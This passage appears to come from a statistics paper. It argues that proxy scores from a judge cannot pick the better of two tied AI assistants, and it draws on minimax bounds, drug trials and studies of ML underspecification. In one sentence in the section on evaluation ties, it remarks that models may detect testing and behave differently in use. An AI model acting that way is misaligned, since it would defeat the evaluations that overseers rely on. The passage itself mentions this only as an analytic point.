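The ½ floor is the extreme case of a general bound that also covers worlds whose scores differ slightly. This bound is part of Le Cam's two-point method, which Chen and colleagues list among the three standard techniques for proving such limits in statistics. Fano's inequality, another of the three, handles many hypotheses at once, such as the rotated worlds.

Let P be the distribution of the whole score history in the A-best world and Q its distribution in the B-best world. (If the rule tosses coins, the history includes the results.) The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event:

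TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

The total variation distance between the two worlds' distributions of histories is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no history can occur in both worlds. For a single score that is 1 with probability 0.52 in one world and 0.50 in the other, the distance is 0.02.

"The rule chooses B" is one such event. The rule errs if this event happens in the A-best world or fails to happen in the B-best world, so its two error probabilities add up to

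P(chooses B) + 1 − Q(chooses B) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

The larger error is at least half of this sum. When the histories have the same distribution, the distance is 0, so the sum is at least 1 and the larger error is again at least ½.

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) derives that 1 − TV is the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum, over all histories, of the smaller of each history's two probabilities. If a rule always favours the world in which the observed history is more likely, its two error probabilities add up to exactly this overlap, so Le Cam's bound on their sum is attainable.

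### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

The total variation distance between two long histories is awkward to calculate, because it is not a simple sum over rounds. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) is easier. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_h P(h) × ln(P(h)/Q(h))

where the sum runs over the histories h. KL is 0 when P and Q are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Unlike total variation, it adds up over rounds, even when the rule chooses options adaptively. Each score contributes the divergence between its distributions in the two worlds, so the total is

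KL(P‖Q) = E[N_A] × (divergence of one A score) + E[N_B] × (divergence of one B score)

where E[N_A] and E[N_B] are the average numbers of scores the rule collects from each assistant in the first world. In an exact tie, each score contributes zero, so a million scores contribute zero.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this total into a lower bound on error. In its best-known form, the two error probabilities add up to at least ½ exp(−KL). If P and Q coincide, the sum is at least ½ and the larger error is at least ¼. Le Cam's bound is twice as strong, giving 1 and ½. The best-known form is weaker because it simplifies the formula, and other versions of the inequality are tighter. The table gives the lower bound on the sum of the two errors under four inequalities.

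| Inequality | Lower bound on the sum | KL = 0 | KL = 0.5 | KL = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 1 − √(KL/2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, square-root form | 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL)) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, common form | ½ exp(−KL) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, improved constant | 0.69 exp(−KL) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Pinsker's inequality is exact for a tie but gives no information once KL reaches 2. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the square-root form, which is also exact for a tie but remains informative at any finite divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant from ½ to e^(−1/e), about 0.69. These inequalities are useful when the scores differ a little, since the induction already gives ½ for an exact tie.

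### When pass rates are nearly equal

Suppose the judge passes 52% of one assistant's answers and 50% of the other's. The company knows that the assistant with the higher pass rate is better, but not which assistant that is. The two possible worlds are now "A passes 52% and B 50%" and the reverse, and the company can use scores to tell them apart.

One score from A has a divergence of

0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.00080

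and one score from B has a divergence of

0.50 × ln(0.50/0.52) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.48) ≈ 0.00080

With n scores from each assistant, the total divergence is about 0.0016n. For the company to err at most 5% of the time in either world, its two errors can add up to at most 0.10. The common form of Bretagnolle–Huber then requires

½ exp(−0.0016n) ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ ln(5)/0.0016 ≈ 1,000

Even a rule that samples adaptively needs an average of about 2,000 scores in total. How it divides them between A and B makes little difference, because scores from the two are almost equally informative.

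A thousand scores per assistant is necessary but not sufficient. When both assistants have the same number of scores, no rule has a lower worst-case error than choosing the one with more passes. With 1,000 scores from each, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 0.022, slightly more than the true difference of 0.02, so this rule still picks the wrong assistant about 19% of the time. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 3,400 scores from each, which costs $68 for the pair at $0.01 a score.

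| Pass rates | Scores per option that Bretagnolle–Huber requires | Scores per option that choosing the higher count needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 40 | 130 |
| 0.52 and 0.50 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 4,000 | 13,500 |
| 0.501 and 0.50 | 400,000 | 1.35 million |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Halving the difference in pass rates roughly quadruples the number of scores needed. A company that collects enough scores can still reach 5% error as long as the difference is above zero. If there is no difference, the divergence stays at zero however many scores the company collects, so the smallest error it can guarantee remains ½.

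All the finite numbers in the table depend on knowing that the higher pass rate belongs to the better assistant. Without that knowledge, either ranking can fit the scores, as in the earlier example with pass rates of 90% and 10%, so the ½ floor applies again.

Exact and near ties are easy to confuse when writing down a model, but more data can help only with a near tie. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) uses the two-world method to study biased human feedback. A learner can request up to n comparisons between answers, and the feedback is biased on a share α of prompts. On those prompts, a comparison favours the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the worst-case loss of (γ/4) exp(−nακ), where γ is the value at stake and κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε). With α = 1% and ε = 0.05, the bound falls from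 0.25γ with no comparisons to 0.20γ after 1,000 and 0.03γ after 10,000, which suggests that collecting more comparisons can reduce the loss.

That reading fails if there are only two answers and the better one differs between the worlds. Let ε = 0.1. In the first world, answer 1 is better and wins 60% of comparisons. In the second, answer 2 is better but wins only 40%, so answer 1 again wins 60%. Gaikwad's proof treats the learner as seeing whether each comparison favoured the better answer, but a real record shows only which answer won. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds, and the floor is γ/2 for any number of comparisons. The published floor is lower, so it is still valid. Gaikwad proposes a device that identifies the prompts with biased feedback, but it would not help here because the win rates on those prompts are the same in both worlds.

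### Partial monitoring

Computer scientists study a wider family of problems called *partial monitoring*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives some feedback but does not see the loss directly. Ordinary bandit problems are the special case where the feedback reveals the loss. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) traces the study of finite games of this kind to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, who in 2001 separated the "hopeless" games from the rest.

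*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) classifies these games by how fast the best strategy's worst-case regret must grow with the number of rounds, n. Regret is the total loss minus the loss from always playing the best single action. The classification omitted games with certain actions that are never the only best choice, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) extended it to all finite games.

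| Class | Growth of worst-case regret | Order of magnitude at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √n, up to logarithmic factors | 1,000 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 |

The average regret per round falls towards zero as the learner keeps playing, except in hopeless games, the last class.

Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example that closely matches the problem of the two assistants. A filter must label each message spam or not spam, loses 1 for every wrong label, and receives the same signal whatever it does. The two labels correspond to choosing A and choosing B, and whether a message is spam corresponds to which assistant is better, so this is the company's problem without labels. A filter that guesses at random loses about n/2 over n messages, while always answering "spam" or always answering "not spam" might have lost nothing.

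A game is hopeless if its feedback can never reveal the difference in loss between two actions that might be best. To reveal the difference, we must be able to assign a number to each combination of action and signal so that, for every hidden state, the numbers for the signals it produces add up to the loss difference. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this condition *global observability*. The spam example fails this condition. The loss from calling a message spam, minus the loss from calling it not spam, is −1 if the message is spam and +1 if it is not. Both states produce the same signals, so the numbers have the same total in both and cannot match both differences.

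The game's class changes if the filter has a third action, answering "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and produces one signal for spam and another for legitimate mail. Attaching −1 to the first signal, +1 to the second and 0 to everything else gives the required totals. The game is then hard if c is above ½ and easy if c is between 0 and ½. If c = 0, the filter can always answer "don't know" and have no regret. In the company's case, the third action is paying for an expert review. A review serves no customer and would be a poor permanent choice, but the game is hopeless without it.

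A game can have two actions with the same feedback without being hopeless. "Spam" and "not spam" still have the same feedback after the filter gains its third action, but the game is no longer hopeless. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) illustrates hopeless games with two actions that have the same feedback, which is right when no other action is informative.

The company makes one final choice, whereas the filter in these games accumulates losses with every message. This difference matters little in a tie, because if the company uses the chosen assistant for n customers, its worst-case expected regret in the published pair is at least 0.1n, which grows in proportion to n as in the hopeless class.

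### What a prior adds

A manager may object that the worst case won't occur every time. For example, if A comes from a developer whose assistants have usually been better, the manager might put the probability of the A-best world at 80%. The manager then cares about the average error across the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

Bayes' rule shows how the scores should change the 80%. After a score history h, the probability of the A-best world is

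0.8 × P(h) / (0.8 × P(h) + 0.2 × Q(h))

Because P(h) = Q(h), the two factors cancel and the posterior is 0.8 again. It equals the prior after any number of scores. The manager should choose A and will be wrong 20% of the time, which is much better than 50%. But the manager could have made the same choice, with the same chance of error, before paying for any scores.

| Rule | Error in the A-best world | Error in the B-best world | Average error with an 80% prior on A | Average error with a 50% prior |
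|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 0% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Always choose B | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the higher average score, with a coin toss if equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Following the scores is worse here than ignoring them. With a thousand scores from each assistant, one will usually lead by a point or two by chance, and a manager who picks that assistant because of its lead raises the error from 20% to 50%.

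The last column also shows that the error floor does not depend on an unlikely world. When the two worlds are equally likely, every proxy-only rule has an average error of exactly ½. A rule's worst-case error is always at least its average error under any prior, an inequality that Chen and colleagues use as the first step of their general bound. The worst-case error is therefore also at least ½. For K equally likely rotated worlds, every proxy-only rule that makes a choice has an average error of exactly 1 − 1/K.

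The manager's 80% prior has to come from something other than these scores, such as labels from earlier products or knowledge of how the assistants work. If that prior is wrong and the developer's assistants are better half the time, always choosing A errs half the time, and the manager can't detect this from the scores.

The option most likely to be best also doesn't always have the lowest expected regret. Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better by 0.1 and a 20% chance that B is better by 0.9. The expected regret is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for choosing A and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for choosing B. The manager should therefore choose B, even though A has an 80% chance of being better.

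Scores can still change a manager's mind when the prior includes worlds with different score distributions. If the manager already believed that the judge adds ten points to B's pass rate, a tie would be evidence that A is better.

### A tied proxy and a misleading one

When two options have the same score distribution, a rule that follows the scores picks the wrong one half the time, however many scores it uses. The error rate is higher when the proxy tends to give the worse option higher scores. Suppose assistant A is better than assistant B, but the judge passes 45% of A's answers and 55% of B's. A company that chooses the assistant with the higher pass rate will be wrong about 92% of the time after 100 scores from each, and almost always after 1,000.

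Ao and colleagues report a simulation of this kind, in which the judge's bias differed between options and the policy that never obtained a label identified the best option in 0% of runs. A uniform random choice among K options would have been right in 1/K of them. The policy's 100% error shows how badly one proxy-only rule can fail, and it exceeds the floor of 1 − 1/K, the smallest worst-case error that any such rule can achieve.

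A reliably misleading proxy contains useful information. If the company knew that the judge favoured the worse assistant, it could choose the one with the lower pass rate and be right almost every time. Without that knowledge, B could also be the better assistant, and the minimax error is ½ again. If the pass rates are exactly tied, even knowing whether a higher rate indicates the better or the worse assistant would not help, because neither has the higher rate.

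## Cases where scores tie and outcomes differ

In the proof, both assistants have an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, but two real options will almost never match so precisely. The failure matters in practice only if real options come close to a tie and still differ in their outcomes. Checking this requires measuring both the proxy and the true outcome for the same options. Researchers do this in large medical trials, where they track a marker such as blood pressure and also count strokes and deaths.

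### Similar blood pressure, different stroke rates

High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often judge a drug by how far it lowers the pressure. A reading has two numbers, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg): the systolic pressure as the heart beats and the diastolic pressure between beats. The LIFE trial compared treatment based on losartan with treatment based on atenolol, an older drug, in 9,193 people aged 55 to 80 with high blood pressure and a thickened heart muscle. Dahlöf, Devereux and colleagues (2002), in *Cardiovascular morbidity and mortality in the Losartan Intervention For Endpoint reduction*, report these results after at least four years:

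| | Losartan | Atenolol |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fall in systolic pressure (standard deviation) | 30.2 (18.5) | 29.1 (19.2) |
| Mean fall in diastolic pressure (standard deviation) | 16.6 (10.1) | 16.8 (10.1) |
| Patients who had a stroke | 232 | 309 |
| Patients who had a heart attack | 198 | 188 |
| Deaths from cardiovascular disease | 204 | 234 |

The risk of stroke was 25% lower with losartan than with atenolol (95% confidence interval 11% to 37%). If the true outcome is 1 for a patient who avoids a stroke and 0 otherwise, θ is about 0.950 for losartan and 0.933 for atenolol, a difference of 17 strokes per thousand patients. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The trial compared the drugs on about ten outcomes, and the p-value for stroke was 0.001, so chance alone would produce a result this strong on at least one of them at most about 1% of the time.

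The falls in blood pressure had similar means and similar spreads. If the systolic falls followed normal distributions with the means and standard deviations in the table, the total variation distance between them would be about 0.03. Someone guessing a patient's drug from the fall in systolic pressure would then be right about 51% of the time. This is good evidence that the distributions nearly match, but not proof, because distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can still differ in shape.

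The tie was not exact. Merck's prescribing information for losartan, *Cozaar PI*, gives final average pressures of 144.1/81.3 mm Hg for losartan and 145.4/80.9 for atenolol. The systolic difference of 1.3 is statistically significant and favours losartan, the drug with fewer strokes. The diastolic difference of 0.4 favours atenolol but could easily be chance. Dahlöf and colleagues conclude that losartan seems to have benefits beyond lowering blood pressure.

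The trial's procedure helped produce the near tie. Doctors aimed for a blood pressure below 140/90 in every patient. If a patient missed that target, they added a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed salt and water, and then doubled the dose of losartan or atenolol if necessary. Adjusting treatment until the marker reaches a target pushes the marker towards the same value under every option. Engineers do something similar if they adjust each assistant until the judge accepts 90% of its answers.

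The match also covers only blood pressure at trough, when the effect of the previous dose is at its lowest, because staff took no readings at other times. The drugs may have differed in the hours between, and more frequent readings might have separated them. Options can therefore tie on the recorded proxy and still differ in something the same instrument could have measured.

Whether blood pressure was a misleading proxy depends on the outcome a doctor cares about. Heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, and the difference in cardiovascular deaths could have been due to chance. The risk of the trial's main outcome, which combined strokes, heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, was 13% lower with losartan, mostly because there were fewer strokes.

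Among the 533 Black patients, that combined outcome was instead more common on losartan (46 of 270 patients, 17%) than on atenolol (29 of 263, 11%), although blood pressure fell by similar amounts in Black and non-Black patients. Merck cautions that the reversal may be chance, as results in small subgroups often are. If the reversal is real, the drugs rank in opposite orders in the two groups despite similar blood-pressure readings, much like in the A-best and B-best worlds.

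### A small difference in pressure and twice the heart failure

The ALLHAT trial compared several blood-pressure drugs, including doxazosin and the diuretic chlorthalidone. *Major cardiovascular events in hypertensive patients randomized to doxazosin vs chlorthalidone* (2000) reports results for 9,067 patients on doxazosin and 15,268 on chlorthalidone, all aged 55 or over. After four years, 8.13% of the doxazosin group had developed heart failure, compared with 4.45% of the chlorthalidone group.

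An independent committee had recommended ending the doxazosin treatment early after an interim analysis. Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect that led to the stop. But the estimated risk ratio was 2.04, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.79.

Blood pressure was less closely matched than in LIFE. A follow-up analysis, *Relationship of antihypertensive treatment regimens and change in blood pressure* (2002), found that average systolic pressure during the trial was 3 mm Hg higher on doxazosin than on chlorthalidone, while average diastolic pressure was no higher. The distributions also differed. The American Academy of Family Physicians' digest *Tips from Other Journals* reports that 54% of the doxazosin group and 61% of the chlorthalidone group had reached the target pressure after two years, and 58% and 64% after four years.

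A doctor who chose by systolic pressure would therefore have picked chlorthalidone, the drug with less heart failure. The proxy ranked the drugs correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. Patient Care Online's *Should we be prescribing α-blockers to control hypertension* cites trials in older patients suggesting that a 3 mm Hg difference could explain a 10% to 20% increase in heart failure, but the actual increase was about 100%. When the follow-up analysis adjusted for blood pressure during the trial, the risk ratio fell only from 2.04 to 2.00.

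That adjustment is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the two drugs affected the pressures it adjusts for. Doctors also gave extra drugs to 68% of the doxazosin patients and 59% of the chlorthalidone patients to bring their blood pressure to the target. Without the extra drugs, the two groups' pressures might have differed more.

The small difference in blood pressure was a fair guide to other outcomes. The risk of ALLHAT's main outcome, death from coronary disease or a non-fatal heart attack, was almost the same in both groups (a ratio of 1.03). Overall mortality hardly differed either, so the choice of drug mattered little for survival.

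### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

Machine-learning researchers can produce much closer ties, because they can train the same system many times. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples from the same source as the training data.

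The fifty classifiers identified 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Each answer is either right or wrong, so two classifiers with equal accuracy have the same score distribution. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Suppose a firm wants one of these classifiers for a camera that produces pixelated photographs. The true outcome is then accuracy on those photographs. If the fifty accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst classifiers will typically be about 11 points apart, and a random choice will have an expected regret of about 5 points.

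The tiny differences in ordinary accuracy would not help the firm choose a model. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on each of the corrupted versions, and the confidence intervals all included zero. The problem remained with the larger BiT model. Across thirty training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for its ordinary accuracy and 1.9 points for its accuracy on low-contrast images.

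Comparing individual answers would reveal that the classifiers differ, since pairs of ResNet-50 classifiers with matching accuracy disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs. But as with the two assistants on shared questions, we still couldn't tell from this which option is better at the job that matters.

But pixelation at maximum strength is an extreme test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points, so a firm whose customers take similar pictures would lose little by choosing at random.

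D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 language models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

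In the pixelation example, labeling the images takes almost no work, because a pixelated photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The firm could run the extra test and pick the option that performs best. It is harder to know in advance that pixelation will matter.

### Language models with the same training loss

Researchers often compare language models by their pre-training loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct missing word. A lower loss means the model predicts missing words better. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with equal loss are equally useful for other tasks in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*.

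One experiment used artificial text generated from a known set of grammatical rules, which made it possible to calculate the lowest loss any model could achieve, 3.196. It compared two models of the same design and size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with an additional objective intended to make it less useful for later tasks without raising its loss. It also tested a hypothetical "lookup table" that represents each sentence only by the exactly correct word probabilities. The later tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in the text.

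| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Equal average losses can come from different distributions, but the two trained models can differ very little because both are close to the minimum loss. A model's loss equals the minimum plus the average KL divergence between the true word probabilities and the model's, and the trained models are only 0.008 and 0.010 above the minimum. Both must therefore predict nearly the correct probabilities almost everywhere, and so nearly the same probabilities as each other.

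They still perform differently on the later tasks because models with the same predictions can have different internal representations of a sentence, and Liu and colleagues train a small classifier on those representations for the later tasks. The lookup table is the clearest case, with the lowest loss of the three but the worst accuracy on both tasks, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would mean choosing the worst option.

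Liu and colleagues also found differences between ordinary models, which are more likely candidates in a real comparison than an adversarially trained model or a lookup table. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 and 4.5 percentage points on two artificial datasets and by 2.0 points on the most realistic of the three datasets, text generated by the language model OPT. They could reach near-minimal loss only because their datasets were simple, and they considered it impractical for large-scale real text at the time.

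Another easy measurement, flatness, did distinguish the models. A model is *flat* if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the spoiled one 50.2%, and by the measure that Liu and colleagues used, the ordinary model was more than twice as flat. Flatter models also did better in their other comparisons. Someone choosing between models with the same loss could therefore pick the flatter one, but would need a reason to trust flatness. Liu and colleagues had a reason because they had measured accuracy on the later tasks, which required labels. They also proved, for a simple language of matching brackets, that the flattest solution transfers to a related task.

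### How AI evaluations produce ties

A score with a maximum can't distinguish between options that both reach it. Suppose two coding assistants complete the same 200 programming tasks, and an automatic test checks each program. If every program passes, both assistants score 1 on every task. Their underlying pass rates may still differ slightly, since 200 straight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

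Coding assistants may have the same pass rate on automatic tests even though the programmers who have to maintain the code strongly prefer one of them. The tests check whether a program gives the right results in the cases their author thought of, and a program can pass while being hard to read or change. Harder tasks would probably break the tie, but they would not show whose code is easier to maintain unless assistants that solve harder tasks also tend to write more maintainable code.

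Screening also produces near ties, because the surviving options all have high scores. If the acceptance rates of a hundred prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, two prompts picked at random differ by 5.6 points on average, but the top two differ by only about 1.8. Ranking prompts this close can take thousands of scores for each, and even a small difference in bias between them could reverse the order.

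Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently in use, so two models that behave alike in a test may still differ with customers.

### How far the small differences can guide a choice

None of the medical cases is an exact tie, and the fifty classifiers come closest to one. In a near tie, the chooser can still follow whatever small difference remains. Doing so would have had mixed results:

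| Comparison | Remaining difference in the proxy | Did it favour the better option? |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE, systolic pressure | 1.3 mm Hg lower on losartan | Yes, for strokes |
| LIFE, diastolic pressure | 0.4 mm Hg lower on atenolol | No, for strokes |
| ALLHAT, systolic pressure | 3 mm Hg lower on chlorthalidone | Yes, for heart failure |
| ALLHAT, diastolic pressure | None | No preference |
| Fifty image classifiers | Standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy | No clear relation |
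| Ordinary and spoiled language models | Loss 0.002 lower for the ordinary model | Yes |
| Ordinary model and lookup table | Loss 0.008 lower for the lookup table | No |

This table cannot show how often proxies mislead, because its cases are not a representative sample. LIFE and ALLHAT are well known partly because their results were surprising, and a trial in which similar blood pressures led to similar outcomes attracts less attention. D'Amour and colleagues designed their tests to expose hidden differences, and Liu and colleagues trained one of their models to have such a difference. A reliable estimate would require a large set of experiments chosen without regard to their results.

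## Assumptions under which scores would suffice

Theorem 3.5 allows the link between scores and true outcomes to differ freely between options. A company with good reason to restrict that link may be able to choose by score, or at least limit its regret. It might assume that a given score predicts the same true outcome whichever option earned it, that the judge's average error is small, that several judges make unrelated mistakes, or that the judge ranks options correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. None of these assumptions follows from the scores alone, so the company needs another way to check the one it relies on.

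### The surrogacy condition

Medical statisticians call the assumption of a common link *surrogacy*. A marker satisfies it if, among patients with the same marker value and the same characteristics before treatment, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help predict the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces the condition to a 1989 paper by Prentice. In the company's case, surrogacy would mean that an accepted answer is worth the same on average whichever assistant wrote it.

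Economists use surrogacy to predict slow outcomes from quick ones. The *surrogate index* of Athey and colleagues is the average long-term outcome among people with given short-term measurements and characteristics. Researchers estimate it from older records that contain both kinds of outcome, then average its predictions for each arm of a new experiment that has only short-term data. Besides surrogacy and random assignment, the method needs *comparability*, meaning that the relationship in the old records also holds in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) observes that both surrogacy, across treatments, and comparability, across datasets, require one relationship to stay fixed.

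We have already seen that a common link makes options with tied scores equally good, so surrogacy can't help the company find a winner. With slightly different score distributions, a common link still limits how far apart the true outcomes can be:

|θ_A − θ_B| ≤ TV × (highest value of the link − lowest value of the link)

TV is the total variation distance between the two score distributions, and the link gives the mean true outcome at each score. In the LIFE trial, TV was about 0.03 for the fall in systolic pressure, and the share of patients who avoided a stroke differed by 0.017 between the two drugs. If both drugs had the same link, that difference would require stroke risk to vary by more than 50 percentage points across falls in pressure. Only about 6% of the patients had a stroke, so the two drugs very probably had different links.

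*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits surrogacy into two requirements. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measurements, and no unobserved factor may influence both the measurements and the outcome. Adding short-term measurements makes the first requirement easier to defend, but the second can fail even when the first holds. Suppose people with more free time click more on a website and also keep their subscriptions longer, and a new design raises everyone's clicks. Users of the new design then have less free time on average than users of the old design with the same number of clicks, so the same number of clicks predicts a lower chance of staying subscribed under the new design.

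The company could also add a measurement, such as length, and assume that accepted answers of the same length are equally good, whichever assistant wrote them. This could break the tie, because the assistants' answers differ in length. But if all of A's answers are short and all of B's are long, labels on A's answers don't show how good long answers are. The company would also need labels on B's answers, or an assumption about how value changes with length.

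### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked how often decisions based on a surrogate index match decisions based on longer-run results. They used 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms in total. The long-run outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days. A linear model predicted this average from the proxy, which was the same measure on each of the first 14 days. They fitted the model either to the same members' records from before the test or to data from a similar test, and the two versions gave closely matching results.

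| Comparison of 14-day and 63-day results | Figure |
|---|---|
| Same statistical conclusion | About 95% |
| Arms the index would launch that also had a significantly positive 63-day effect | 79% |
| Arms with a significantly positive 63-day effect that the index would also launch | 65% |
| Arms the index would launch that had a significantly negative 63-day effect | None |

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always reported "no significant effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index gave a non-significant result for about 86.5% of arms, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them, which is more than 95% agreement allows.

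The 65% matters more for choosing among options, because the index would have missed about a third of the arms that were significantly better than the existing version after two months. Zhang and colleagues still favour the shorter tests, because a firm could compensate by running about 53% more of them. That makes sense for a company with many ideas to try and low costs per test, but it does not help one that must choose correctly between two particular assistants.

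The Netflix proxy also has an advantage over a judge's score because it is part of the outcome it predicts. The first 14 days count towards the 63-day average, so any chance difference between the groups on those days affects both results.

Other firms report similar experience, with exceptions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that the public literature overstates reversals because they are more interesting. The paper cites a 2012 study by Microsoft researchers, who found no experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction.

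The exceptions are mostly changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, removed some of its usual quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months.

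The two assistants are more like these exceptions than like a typical product change, because B's polish, like clickbait, makes its answers look better than they are. Many of the experts doubted that their own short-term measures satisfied surrogacy. They noted that firms have so few long experiments that a validation often lacks the statistical power to detect a violation.

### Calibrating the judge once for all options

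The company might measure the judge's error rates and correct for them, instead of assuming that a score has the same value for every option. The cheapest way is to pool labelled answers from both assistants and estimate one pair of error rates for both.

In the earlier example with error rates, A succeeds on 60% of questions and B on 40%, but the judge passes half of each assistant's answers. With equal numbers of labels from each, the pooled true-positive rate is (0.42 + 0.32) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.74, and the pooled false-positive rate is (0.08 + 0.18) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.26. Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate, q, gives the correction

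θ = (q − u) / (t − u)

where t is the true-positive rate and u the false-positive rate.

| Rates used | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (0.50 − 0.26) / (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.5 | (0.50 − 0.26) / (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.5 |
| Each assistant's own | (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.6 | (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.4 |

The pooled correction gets the average of the two success rates right but doesn't show the difference between them. A different mix of labels would change the pooled rates, but the two estimates would still be equal because the company would put the same three numbers into the same formula for both assistants.

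When pass rates differ, a pooled correction still can't improve the choice. As long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, the option with the higher pass rate also has the higher corrected estimate. With the pooled rates above, pass rates of 48% for A and 52% for B would become success rates of about 46% and 54%. The correction would double B's lead even if A were better. Fiedler warned that a shared calibration can make the worse model look better in this way.

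To correct the comparison, the company must calibrate the judge separately for each option, on the kinds of questions that option will face. That requires labels from every option, and the company can use the same labels to compare the options directly.

### A limit on the judge's bias

Suppose the company can't measure each option's bias but is confident that it is small. Let β be the largest possible difference, in either direction, between any option's mean score and its mean true outcome. Call the option with the higher mean score the leader and the other the rival, and let g be the leader's mean score minus the rival's. The company has enough scores to know g almost exactly.

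The judge might overrate the leader by β and underrate the rival by β, or the reverse. The leader's mean true outcome minus the rival's can therefore be anything from g − 2β to g + 2β, provided both mean scores are at least β away from 0 and 1. If g is greater than 2β, the leader is certainly better. If g is smaller, either option could be better with the same scores, so the error floor is still ½.

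The bound does reduce regret, however. Suppose the company chooses the leader with probability p.

1. If the rival is better, it is better by at most 2β − g. The company's expected regret is then at most p(2β − g).
2. If the leader is better, it is better by at most 2β + g. The expected regret is then at most (1 − p)(2β + g).
3. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal.

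Setting them equal gives

p = (2β + g) / (4β)

and a worst-case regret of

(2β + g)(2β − g) / (4β) = β − g²/(4β)

For β = 0.1 and g = 0.1, the company should choose the leader with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.1 − 0.01/0.4 = 0.075. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

| Rule | Regret if the rival is better by 0.1 | Regret if the leader is better by 0.3 | Worst-case error |
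|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.05 | 0.15 | 50% |
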